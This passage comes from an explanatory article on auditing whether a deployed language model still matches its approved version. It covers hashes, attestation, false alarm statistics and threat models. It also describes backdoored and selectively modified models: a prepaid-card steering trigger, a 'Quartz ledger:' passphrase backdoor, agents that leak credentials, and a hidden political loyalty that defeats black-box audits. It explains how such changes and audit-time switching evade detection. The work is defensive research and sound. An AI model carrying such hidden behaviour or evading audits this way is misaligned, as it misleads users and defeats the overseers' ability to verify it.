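# Post-deployment audits of AI models under limited trust: what an adversary who edits model weights can and cannot hide

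## What does the audit compare, and whom does the verifier distrust?

A post-deployment audit of an AI model checks whether the model now answering users is still the one that was tested and approved. The question arises whenever one organisation approves a model and another runs it. A hospital, bank or government office may test a language model, approve it and hand it to a hosting company. After that, the approving organisation sees only what the company's servers send back. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls the underlying difficulty the edit problem and uses an audited model as an example. Whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists as its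 question 63 how anyone can verify that the audited version of a model is the deployed version.

The existing partial answers each work against some adversaries and fail against others, so it helps to establish what the audit compares and who might be cheating before judging any of them.

### The two models under comparison

In a hypothetical case, a government agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about public benefits, such as who qualifies for housing support, which form to file and how the money arrives. It picks an open model (one that anyone can download) with 8 billion parameters, tests it on a few thousand questions, approves it and hires a contractor to host it. Some months later, someone alters the model. When a claimant without a bank account asks how to receive payments, the model now recommends one company's prepaid card, which charges fees, and leaves out the free alternatives.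 Its other answers are almost unchanged.

Someone altered the model's weights, or parameters. These are numbers in large matrices, set by training, and they hold nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another of the same design. The serving software turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them through the matrices layer by layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). At two bytes per weight, the agency's model is a file of about 16 gigabytes. Writing different numbers into that file can change what the model recommends without any change to the program code.

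The exact version that the agency tested and accepted is the *approved baseline*, and the model that answers claimants today is the *deployed model*. The agency, or an auditor whom it hires, is the *verifier*. The contractor is the *host*: it stores and runs the deployed model, and it may be dishonest, or honest with an intruder on its servers. For any one weight matrix, the *weight difference* is

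ΔW = W(deployed) − W(baseline).

If ΔW is zero in every matrix, the two sets of weights are identical. Several methods make it nonzero. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. An *adapter* adds a small set of weights, usually the product of two thin matrices, to change a model without retraining all of it. *Model editing* computes a change to a few matrices to alter a single fact or association. An attacker can also overwrite weights directly. These methods leave different traces in ΔW.

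The prepaid-card change is a *selective modification*, which alters the model's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. The *trigger* is the situation that sets it off, here a question about paying without a bank account. A change this narrow is more worrying than a generally worse model because ordinary quality tests rarely include the trigger.

The verifier can keep the baseline as a full copy, as a hash or as a record of answers, and the choice limits what it can do later. A hash is a short value that a fixed public procedure computes from a file. The common procedure SHA-256 reduces the 16 gigabytes to 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The hash can therefore serve as a *commitment*, a value that fixes a set of weights so that a later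 change to them is detectable. An agency that kept only the hash could learn whether the weights had changed, but it could not compute ΔW or find out what the change does.

The verifier's access to the deployed model matters just as much. With *output-only access*, it can send inputs and read answers. With *weight access*, it can read the weights that it is told are deployed, but a host can show one file and run another. Ruling this out requires *attestation* (a signed statement from secure hardware about which code and weights it loaded) or an equivalent mechanism.

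A deployed service also includes more than its weights. *FARE* (2026), which covers audits of image generators after certification, separates the model checkpoint, a saved file of weights, from the inference pipeline, which is everything around the weights when the model runs. Both affect the outputs. For a chatbot, the pipeline includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the host places before every conversation. A contractor who writes "recommend the prepaid card" into the system prompt does the same harm as one who edits the weights, but ΔW stays at zero, so a perfect weight audit would pass the service. The agency's approval should therefore specify the pipeline as well as the file, even though the weights are harder to check and get most of the attention here.

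*FARE* also splits the audit into two phases, and the same split applies to text models. In enrolment, the auditor collects material from the certified system while it can still trust what it is looking at. All its knowledge of the baseline has to come from this phase. In verification, after deployment, it must decide whether new outputs fit that material. It has no samples of cheating systems to train on, because it cannot know in advance which ones it will meet.

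### Same model, safe model, whose model?

The agency wants what security specialists call integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define in *AI Integrity* as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. Information security also covers confidentiality (keeping the weights from thieves) and availability (keeping the service up), and they argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Customers notice an outage the same day, and a stolen model costs its owner money, but a model with one altered answer keeps working, so the change may go unnoticed.

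An integrity check tests whether the deployed model matches the approved baseline, so passing it is only as reassuring as the approval itself. If the agency's tests missed something, a model that matches the baseline bit for bit can still give dangerous advice. A mismatch can also be harmless, for example if the contractor fixed how the model formats dates.

In exchange, the verifier only has to compare the model with the reference, which is much easier than testing whether the model is safe. A safety test requires someone to imagine how the model might be unsafe, and few people would think of prepaid cards. With weight access, the agency could find a nonzero ΔW without ever having thought about payment cards. With output-only access, the advantage is smaller because some question still has to hit the trigger or come near it, but even then the agency only has to notice that the answer changed,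 without knowing which answer is the bad one.

Another use of audits is to establish who owns a model. A developer may suspect that a competitor has taken its weights, fine-tuned them a little and put them on sale. It then wants evidence of the model's origin that survives fine-tuning, compression and any other changes the competitor has made. Reuel and colleagues discuss proof-of-learning, in which a developer uses records of a training run to show that it did the computing that produced the weights. They also report that later researchers found ways to forge such proofs with little computation. Watermarks and fingerprints inside models serve the same purpose as proof-of-learning.

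An integrity check, by contrast, should react to the changes that an ownership mark is built to withstand. If the agency ran a good ownership test on the altered benefits model, the test would correctly identify it as a descendant of the approved model, but would not reveal that it had been altered.

This distinction matters in practice because people do use identification tools as audits. Fingerprinting methods identify which known model a service most resembles, and a slightly altered copy of the claimed model will still resemble the claimed model most. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how customers might check which model stands behind a coding assistant, tested both kinds of method. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a substitute looks more suspicious than an honest service, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the open model Qwen3.5-27B, against the substitute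 that was hardest for each method, one fingerprinting method scored 0.57 and another 0.04, even after recalibration in their favour. At 0.04, the substitute nearly always looked more genuine than the honest service. A test built to compare whole output distributions also did badly on that model, at 0.37, so a method designed for the audit's question can still be too insensitive to answer it.

### Honest reasons for a mismatch

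The deployed model's answers can differ from the baseline's even when nobody has tampered with it, mostly for harmless reasons. Checking outputs therefore takes more than asking both models the same question and comparing their answers.

Rounding is the most basic reason the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of additions per token, in parallel, and their order depends on the chip, the software version and how many requests the server is processing at once (the batch size). Usually the error is too small to matter. But when two candidate tokens are almost equally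 likely, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of the output from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same input through the same software 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) attributes most of the variation between runs to missing information about the set-up rather than to randomness. When the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size were all fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit. The only real exception Cankaya found was a handful of routines for certain compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order the chip finishes them. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor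 and predicts the exact results of several kinds of NVIDIA chip. On this account, a verifier that knows the full set-up can recompute an answer and demand an exact match.

That is a big gain for anyone who can get the information. The agency's contract could require the host to log the set-up and batch size for every request, and the batch size adds only one integer to each record. A member of the public who pays for access to a website's model has no such contract. Some honest hosts will also run more than one set-up. *TAO* (2025), a verification scheme for outsourced computation, treats differences between hardware platforms as permanent in production systems and checks results up to a stated tolerance for each operation.

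Cankaya ranks the sources of difference roughly by size, with number format and precision first, then the code used for the attention step (where the model weighs earlier tokens against each other), then the chip type, then batch size and the rest. The largest source includes *quantization*, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This shrinks the agency's file from 16 gigabytes to about 4 and makes the model cheaper to serve. It also changes practically every weight, so the hash no longer matches and ΔW is nonzero nearly everywhere, yet the model behaves much as before. Whether that counts as tampering depends on what the agency agreed to.

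Hosts have a motive to alter the models they serve. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that serving large models is expensive, and that customers want fast replies but can see almost nothing of what runs behind the interface. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 had a different output distribution from Meta's released weights. The test cannot distinguish cost-cutting quantization from a watermark, a fine-tune or a bug, and only some of these would breach anyone's trust, so the result does not prove cheating.

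The audit must also account for authorised updates. Reuel and colleagues point out that modern AI products are assemblies of models and filters that change throughout their life, possibly more often than anyone audits them. They suggest registries that track a model through its versions, but acknowledge that it is unclear what a registry should record or how anyone would verify the entries. The agency needs to record each update it authorises as a new approved baseline, with its own hash and recorded answers. Otherwise, the next audit will compare the service with a model the agency has retired.

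All this is why a tolerant test, one that allows small differences, has to put up with some false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues set the problem out as a standard hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis the host followed the specification, and any discrepancy is harmless numerical noise. The verifier computes a score S that measures how far the answers diverge from its own trusted run, and flags the host if S exceeds a threshold τ. The *false alarm rate* is then

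α = Pr(S > τ | honest host),

and the rate of missed modifications is Pr(S ≤ τ | modified model). Raise τ and the false alarms go down while the misses go up.

The agency can't eliminate false alarms by setting τ above every score that an honest run has produced. If it calibrates on 99 honest runs and sets τ at the highest score among them, the next honest run has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher, since each of the hundred runs is equally likely to have the highest score. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an agency that audits daily has about a 97% chance of wrongly flagging an honest contractor at least once in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, if the audits are independent). The agency therefore has to treat a single alarm as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for cancelling a contract.

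Verifiers can shrink the noise. Language models usually pick tokens at random, weighted by probability, and if the host and verifier share the random seed, the verifier can predict almost every token. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, which included an 8-billion-parameter Llama model like the agency's, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. But the tolerance has to cover every set-up that the verifier accepts as honest, so each extra set-up the host may use gives a dishonest host a bit more room. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled two generations of chip into one honest reference for a different model, a small change in the sampling settings became harder to tell from honest variation, though the test had caught it easily on matched hardware.

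Lu and colleagues show how often audits can wrongly flag an honest host when nobody has specified what the host may do. They tested six published audit methods on nine legitimate configurations of Qwen3.5-27B, including step-by-step reasoning on or off, various system prompts and a lower-precision version. Every method wrongly flagged the honest service in at least one configuration, and three did so in every audit when reasoning was off. Their own evidence did no better when compared with a single fixed reference, producing false positives in 68.6% of audits. Calibrating the same evidence on all nine configurations reduced that rate to 1.4%.

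Collecting more data makes false alarms more common here. Across the open models in the study, the average false alarm rate against the fixed reference rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. The test is working correctly, because the honest service does behave differently from the reference and a larger sample establishes the difference more firmly. The fault lies in the hypothesis that the two behave the same.

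Widening the tolerance fails as well. In three of its authorised configurations, the honest service was further from the default configuration (median separations of 4.6 to 13.5) than three altered versions of the model were (1.7 to 3.1). One of the altered versions no longer refused harmful requests. Any tolerance wide enough to pass the honest host also passes all three altered versions, as the best possible tolerance did in the experiment. Lu and colleagues propose listing the authorised configurations, calibrating on each one separately, and rejecting the host only if none of them explains the evidence. They are reporting on their own method, and coding assistants probably vary more than a benefits chatbot would. Still, writing the list before the audit takes almost no effort.

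A hash comparison avoids these problems because it allows no tolerance. For practical purposes, it accepts identical bytes and flags any difference, however harmless. But it can check only stored files, not what a server computes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced fine-tuning, therefore uses both kinds of test. Hash matching shows that nobody altered the stored records. To check whether the host did the computation honestly, the verifier redoes parts of it and compares the results within a floating-point tolerance.

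### Who might have changed the weights

*Limited trust* means that the verifier names the components it trusts and treats everything else as possibly hostile. It has to trust something, because a verifier that distrusted everything, including its own computer and its own copy of the baseline, could not check anything. A threat model lists what is trusted and what is not, along with what each adversary can do and know.

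Banerjee and Aarne name four actors who might attack a model's integrity: states, insiders, AI agents with goals of their own, and terrorist groups. They exclude criminals who are after money, arguing that ransomware pays better for less effort. That may be right for the frontier models their report covers, but it applies poorly to the benefits chatbot, because altering an 8-billion-parameter model is cheap and a card company that pays for referrals provides a financial motive. Their warning about insiders does apply to the chatbot. Senior staff can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, while junior engineers work directly with the weights without close supervision.

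An adversary's position matters more than its motive because position determines what it can alter. *ServeGuard* (2026), a scheme for certifying adapters, considers a publisher that ships a hidden function in a model that passes its benchmarks, a fine-tuning service that plants something in the adapter before it reaches the customer, and a distributor that swaps the package in transit. It still treats the public base model as trusted, since all parties can download and inspect it. In Lu and colleagues' setting, the host controls the weights, sampling settings, system prompts and number format, while the auditor controls only its own requests. The table sorts the possibilities for the agency's case. *Secret queries* are test inputs with recorded baseline answers that the verifier does not disclose before the audit.

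| Who may act | When | What they can touch | What they know | What the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host (the contractor, or an intruder with full control of its servers) | Any time after approval, including during an audit | Weights, serving software, system prompt, logs, every answer on its way out | The baseline and the audit method, but not the secret queries until they arrive | Its own record of the baseline, its secret queries, any secure hardware it has named |
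| Insider at the host | After approval, for as long as the access lasts | Usually the stored weights or the release process, perhaps not the logs | Internal monitoring and its gaps | The host's other staff, and logs that the insider cannot rewrite |
| Insider at the agency | Before or after approval | The stored baseline, its hash, the test results | The whole audit plan, secret queries included | Copies of the hash that outsiders hold |
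| Supplier of the checkpoint (publisher or download site) | Before approval, or whenever the host fetches the file again | The weights in the file it ships | Public benchmarks, and probably the agency's line of business | Against a download site, the publisher's signed hash. Against the publisher, only the agency's own safety tests |
| Fine-tuning contractor | Before approval, or at an authorised update | Training data, the training run, the weights or adapter it hands back | The task, the agency's examples, the base model | The public base model, as something to compare the result with |
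| Outsider who supplies only training data | Before a training run | The examples and nothing else | The base model, perhaps the data filters | The training run and the weights that come out of it |

The timing column matters because it determines whether comparing the deployed model with the approved baseline can reveal the tampering. If the supplier planted the prepaid-card behaviour before the agency approved the model, the behaviour is part of the baseline. The deployed model then matches the baseline and passes every integrity check, but still steers claimants to the card. Only a safety test, or a comparison with an earlier version that the agency had better reason to trust, could have caught it. The same is true of a fine-tuning contractor who acts before approval, except that an earlier version usually exists, namely the public model the contractor started from.

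The last column is where audits tend to fail without anyone noticing. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), on detecting the removal of a model's refusals from its weights, concludes that such an audit is only as strong as the evidence for the base model it uses. The reference has to come from a hash signed by the publisher or a history attested by secure hardware. The uploader can't be allowed to nominate the base, because an uploader with something to hide could choose one that helps conceal it. The agency should therefore get its baseline from the publisher, not the contractor's server, and leave a copy of the hash with someone outside the building. Banerjee and Aarne likewise regard signed checkpoints and checksums (hashes, in this use) as the most promising defence against an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it in. Bluemke and colleagues would put the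 approved versions in a trusted registry, which would require trusting whoever runs it.

A prudent verifier assumes that adversaries know the audit method. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century: a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. In an audit, the secret queries serve as the key. They give only limited protection against a host, which can try to recognise an audit in progress and answer the verifier with the approved model and everyone else with a different one (*audit-time switching*). Cankaya's work addresses a slightly more cautious opponent, the covert adversary, who cheats wherever monitoring leaves a gap and behaves where detection is likely. Many commercial hosts are probably closer to this than to a determined saboteur. If so, an audit with a merely decent detection rate may be more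 useful for discouraging cheating than for catching it.

### The disagreement over introspection adapters

A dispute from 2026 shows what happens when researchers leave the threat model unstated. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a tool that gets a model to report what it has learned in fine-tuning. They started from one base model and fine-tuned several hundred copies of it, each with a known planted behaviour, such as introducing errors only when a user asks for a spelling correction. Then they trained a single adapter across all the copies so that any copy, with the adapter attached, would describe its own planted behaviour when asked. The hope is that the same adapter will then work on new fine-tuned versions of the same base, with behaviours that nobody has told the auditor about. (It is an adapter in the technical sense, a small set of added weights,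 but here the auditor does the adding.)

The tool works fairly well. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to confess, an automated investigator using the tool identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The investigator gets ten guesses per model, so these scores measure how well it produces a shortlist. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the tool on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests in cipher while behaving normally in plain text. With five guesses allowed, it detected the loss of refusals at least once in seven of the nine.

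The cipher experiment imitates an attack through a fine-tuning service, in which an AI company trains a model on examples uploaded by customers, using its own machines, and keeps the resulting weights. A malicious customer controls only the training examples. This is the last row of the table and the situation the tool's developers had in mind. Their critics assumed instead that a firm gets a fine-tuned model from an outside supplier, who controls the weights, and runs the tool on it before putting it to use. Under this assumption, the critics found that the tool failed to report the planted behaviour.

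The two results don't refute each other, because the two groups tested the tool against different adversaries. The claim that an audit is robust has no fixed meaning until the adversary is specified. The paper begins with the broad worry that fine-tuning by developers or users can leave deliberately harmful behaviour in a model, so a reader could easily assume that the 59% applies to a checkpoint they have downloaded. Much of the literature on auditing models from the inside invites the same mistake, because papers describe the method at length without saying who controlled the weights.

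The benefits agency's contractor stores the model's weights and can change them at any time, but the 59% was measured against an adversary who could not. The published scores would be a reasonable guide to what the tool can find if the agency had instead fine-tuned the model on its own machines with examples from a vendor. It would still need to allow for model size, because the main experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model and the tool got weaker as models got smaller.

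## Why is selective change the main concern, rather than worse service?

Instead of adding a trigger, a host that controls the weights could serve a cheaper model under the approved model's name and keep the savings. Researchers have found many services that seem to do this. But the cheaper model answers every question, so the agency could detect the swap with almost any question. The prepaid-card change affects so few questions that the agency could test the chatbot for months without asking one of them.

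### A definition

Write P₀(y | x) for the probability that the approved baseline gives answer y to input x, and P₁(y | x) for the same probability under the deployed model. Let D(x) be the total variation distance between the two, which is half the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference in probability. It is 0 if the models behave identically on x and 1 if they never give the same answer. Let π be the distribution of ordinary traffic, meaning the questions that claimants really send, in the proportions in which they send them. A change is a selective modification on a set of inputs S if:

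- D(x) ≥ δ for every x in S, where δ is large
- the average of D(x) over π is at most ε, where ε is much smaller than δ
- the adversary gains from the answers on S

These conditions limit how common the trigger can be. Inputs in S add at least δ·π(S) to the average difference, so π(S) ≤ ε/δ. If δ is 0.9 and ε is 0.001, at most one input in 900 can belong to S.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) frames the auditor's problem as testing whether P₁ equals P₀ for all inputs drawn from π. If the trigger is a phrase that no claimant would ever type, P₁ equals P₀ on those inputs even though the model has been altered, so even a perfect test would pass the service.

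### Worse service leaves evidence on most inputs

With a substituted model, D(x) is usually well above zero for most questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three unofficial resellers of well-known models with the official services. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Asking each service twenty questions would usually expose a gap that wide. Statistical tests can also find subtler cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that looks for a host swapping the model on only 10% of requests. Each audit takes 200 requests and costs under 16 cents, and the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

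An adversary who earns more per altered answer can also profit from altering far fewer of them. To use invented figures, suppose the benefits chatbot answers 2 million questions a year, and a cheaper model would save the contractor a hundredth of a cent on each. Replacing every answer would earn the contractor $200 a year. Now suppose one question in 10,000, or 200 a year, comes from a claimant who has no bank account and wants to know how to get paid. If half of these claimants take the card and the card company pays $20 per referral, the contractor makes $2,000 a year by altering 0.01% of its answers.

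Banerjee and Aarne similarly distinguish *sabotage*, which degrades a model's capabilities, from *subversion*, which makes the model work for the attacker. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring, whereas a backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a trigger) can stay dormant throughout an evaluation. But they count a consistent political slant as subversion too, and rate it the least worrying kind because anyone who keeps asking the model about politics will find it. So the difficulty of detecting a change depends more on how narrow it is than on how malicious it is.

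Some degradation is also hard to see. When Cai and colleagues compared several models with versions quantized to 8 bits, the benchmark scores were mostly close. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% and its quantized version 77.84%. Such changes are hard to detect because users get nearly the same answers to everything, which also limits the damage, although Cai and colleagues warn that quantization might affect a model's safety or introduce biases. The damage from a selective modification isn't limited in this way, because the claimant without a bank account gets bad advice however good the average answer is.

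### How many tests would find it?

Suppose that a fraction p of possible test inputs would reveal the change. A randomly chosen test misses it with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

Pr(at least one test reveals the change) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of success, the verifier needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small. The table applies this to the benefits chatbot, assuming that the agency draws its test questions from real traffic (so p is also the share of claimants' questions affected) and that each affected question comes from a different person.

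| Share of inputs that reveal the change (p) | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 3,000 tests find it | Claimants affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | over 99.9% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 26% | 200 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 3% | 20 |

The harm from a selective change grows with the number of people who use the service, but the chance of detecting it grows only with the number of tests. An agency with a few thousand test questions will probably miss a change that misleads 200 people a year.

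By the same formula, if 3,000 tests find nothing, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%, but up to 2,000 claimants could still be misled. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) covers the related problem of what an evaluator can conclude about a dangerous multi-step task when an AI agent has failed every test of every step. Its guarantees depend on a "transport assumption" that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the tests, and the evaluator can't check this from the tests themselves. The agency must similarly assume that its questions hit the trigger at least as often as real traffic does. An adversary who has seen the public benchmarks can pick a trigger that they leave out.

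In practice, p is also smaller than the trigger's share of the traffic, because a test can hit the trigger and still miss the change. Language models answer partly at random, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no failures in a few runs may still have a real chance of failing. If the altered chatbot recommends the card in only 70% of triggered conversations, a p of 0.01% becomes 0.007%, and the agency needs about 43,000 tests instead of 30,000. The grader also has to notice the change. Because the card really is a way to receive payments, a grader who hasn't seen the baseline's answer might well mark the new one correct. The tests also have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of one question about housing support don't count as 300 tests.

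The agency can improve its odds by choosing topics to test instead of sampling at random. If it lists 100 sensitive topics and writes 30 questions on each, payment without a bank account could make up 1% of the test instead of 0.01%, and 299 questions would then be enough for a 95% chance. Someone only has to think of the topic, which is much easier than thinking of prepaid cards specifically.

A list of topics to test does not help an auditor find a trigger that works like a long password. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small model that answers questions about capital cities. If the user suggests a wrong answer, the model ignores it, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 0.88. Two words from a vocabulary of 20,000 make 400 million possible phrases,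 which an auditor with a large budget could conceivably test. Six words make 6.4 × 10²⁵, and testing them all at a million per second would take about two trillion years (assuming that near misses don't activate the trigger). Cryptographic triggers are even harder to find by search.

A password also restricts the adversary, because claimants won't type it. It suits someone who can put the password in the input themselves, for example in an uploaded document. The prepaid-card scheme needs a trigger that ordinary claimants supply without knowing it, and the agency can type anything a claimant can.

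### Why an average score hides the change

Suppose only one of the agency's 3,000 questions is about payment without a bank account. The approved model got 2,700 questions right, for a score of 90%. The altered model gets that one question wrong and scores 89.97%. Using a different random set of 3,000 questions would typically move the score by about half a percentage point, around sixteen times as much as this drop. In general, the score can't fall by more than the share of the test questions that are in S.

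In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured this on agents they had modified to send off the user's credentials in one chosen situation. The modified agents did so in that situation at least 99.6% of the time. Yet across 18 benchmarks, the average scores of the 8-billion-parameter versions ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above it. The 4-billion-parameter versions fell by 5.9 to 6.6 points, a drop that any agency that hadn't authorised fine-tuning should investigate.

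An average score doesn't show which answers changed, which is what the agency most needs to know. If the agency keeps the baseline's answer to every question as well as the overall score, it has a chance of spotting the one that changed.

### Auditors who went looking for a secret loyalty

So far the verifier has sampled without looking for any particular behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors find a hidden behaviour when they suspect one. They modified three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, in support of one politician. The behaviour was meant to appear only if the user already showed extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. It appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions, compared with at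 most 1% of conversations about other politicians and at most 2.5% of those where the user didn't show extreme views.

The models had barely changed on ordinary chat. Lamerton and Roger found that their KL divergence from the original stayed below 0.006. This is the average of ln(P₀/P₁) for each token, weighted by the original model's probabilities, where P₀ is the token's probability under the original model and P₁ is its probability under the changed one. A value of 0.006 means that the tokens the original would have chosen became roughly 0.6% less likely on average.

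The auditors had output-only access and worked at five levels of knowledge. At each level, they tried five scripted techniques on each model, including asking it directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write both sides of the conversation. With ten prompts per technique and three samples per prompt, this gave 150 answers per model at each level. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, after a manual check.

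| What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Also that they can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. As level 2, plus the conditions that set this one off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. As level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

They also ran Petri, an AI agent that holds test conversations with a model and scores the transcripts, 20 times per model at each level. Up to level 4, the modified models scored much like the originals. At level 5, human reviewers saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the conversations. But the reviewers also saw what looked like the same behaviour in 70% of the conversations with the smallest *unmodified* model, so even a fully informed auditor could easily have flagged the wrong model.

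The level 4 results are better for the auditor than they look, because the percentages are per answer, not per audit. A rate of 3.3% means five revealing answers out of 150, and at that rate an audit of 150 independent answers would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. Recognising one is harder, because 35 of the 106 answers that the automated judge flagged across the study were false alarms. Lamerton and Roger could rule these out because they knew exactly what they had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The zeros also come from small samples, and 0 out of 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

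Level 3 is the surprising one because the auditors knew part of the trigger. The trigger combines a politician's name with a condition, and they lacked the name. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible politician with every plausible condition, though they think this would cost too much. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 Petri runs for each pair, it would take 100,000 runs.

The agency has an advantage over these auditors because it has a copy of the baseline. They tried to get each model to confess to the loyalty or act on it, but they didn't give the original the same prompts and compare the answers one by one, so we can't tell from the zeros how well that would have worked. Checking the training data for suspicious examples worked better than questioning the models, but a contractor that has secretly altered the chatbot is unlikely to hand over its training data.

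### The case for worrying about worse service

There is much better evidence that substitution happens. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers. They checked 24 model endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. On safety tests, the resold models scored from somewhat less harmful than the official ones to nearly twice as harmful. A wrong answer to a medical question hurts the person who relies on it, whether the host meant to mislead them or only to save money. Research done through these services may also describe a different model from the one the paper names.

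In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with about 125 scored answers per model. They flagged 7 of the 10 cheap resellers and 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more. The worst got 41% of the Claude questions right, while the official service got them all right. The method can't prove which model was running, and 7 of 35 results changed on a retest. It can also miss a closely related substitute. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time.

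Wu and colleagues also looked for a change more like the prepaid-card one. They asked the resellers for help with code and software installation, screened 3,332 responses for harmful additions and confirmed none. If the responses were independent, the formula above puts the rate of harmful additions for requests like these below about 0.09%. The test would not detect a change whose trigger did not appear in those requests.

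By contrast, researchers themselves made all the selective modifications described in this section. Banerjee and Aarne do report a case from outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher planted text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. But that change came in through training, not through a host after approval. Nobody has caught a host making selective changes. Such changes are hard to catch, but that isn't evidence that hosts make them, because there would also be no known cases if the threat didn't exist.

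So there is still a good case for running the tests for substitution, which take little effort. They target the kind of cheating that researchers keep finding, and they may also catch a badly made selective modification. Pallakonda and colleagues successfully trained in their hidden behaviour in 63 runs, and 25 of those produced a model that also misbehaved on more than 2% of ordinary prompts. If a model misbehaves on 2% of ordinary prompts, testing 149 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

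*ToxScreen* (2026) found a different kind of spill-over in models with planted behaviours. Their mean accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching clean models, but some models' scores shifted by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, one of the four, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores rose for models with a planted slant towards a sentiment or entity, so an agency that looked only for falling scores would have taken the change for an improvement.

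Lamerton and Roger's study also included a careless edit, a cruder version of the 7-billion-parameter model. This version showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about the wrong politician (perhaps nearer 13% after correcting for the judge's errors) and in 5% of those where the user had no extreme views. The scripted audits at levels 1 to 3 still found nothing, because they consisted of questions about the model's loyalties rather than ordinary conversations. At a rate of 5%, 59 ordinary conversations would have had a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

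## How can weights be changed, and what trace does each method leave?

Whoever altered the benefits chatbot might have fine-tuned it, attached an adapter, used model editing or overwritten individual numbers. The method affects which checks on the file will detect the change, but it is only a rough guide to how much the change affects other answers.

### Norm, rank and sparsity

Three measurements describe most of what matters about the weight difference ΔW. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026), a scheme for proving that an update stayed within agreed limits, defines those limits using the same three measurements.

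The *norm* measures size. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²)

Dividing the norm of the change by ‖W‖ gives the size of the change relative to the matrix. The *rank* of the change is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it, where a rank-1 matrix is one whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Its *sparsity* is the share of its entries that are zero, meaning the share of weights that did not change.

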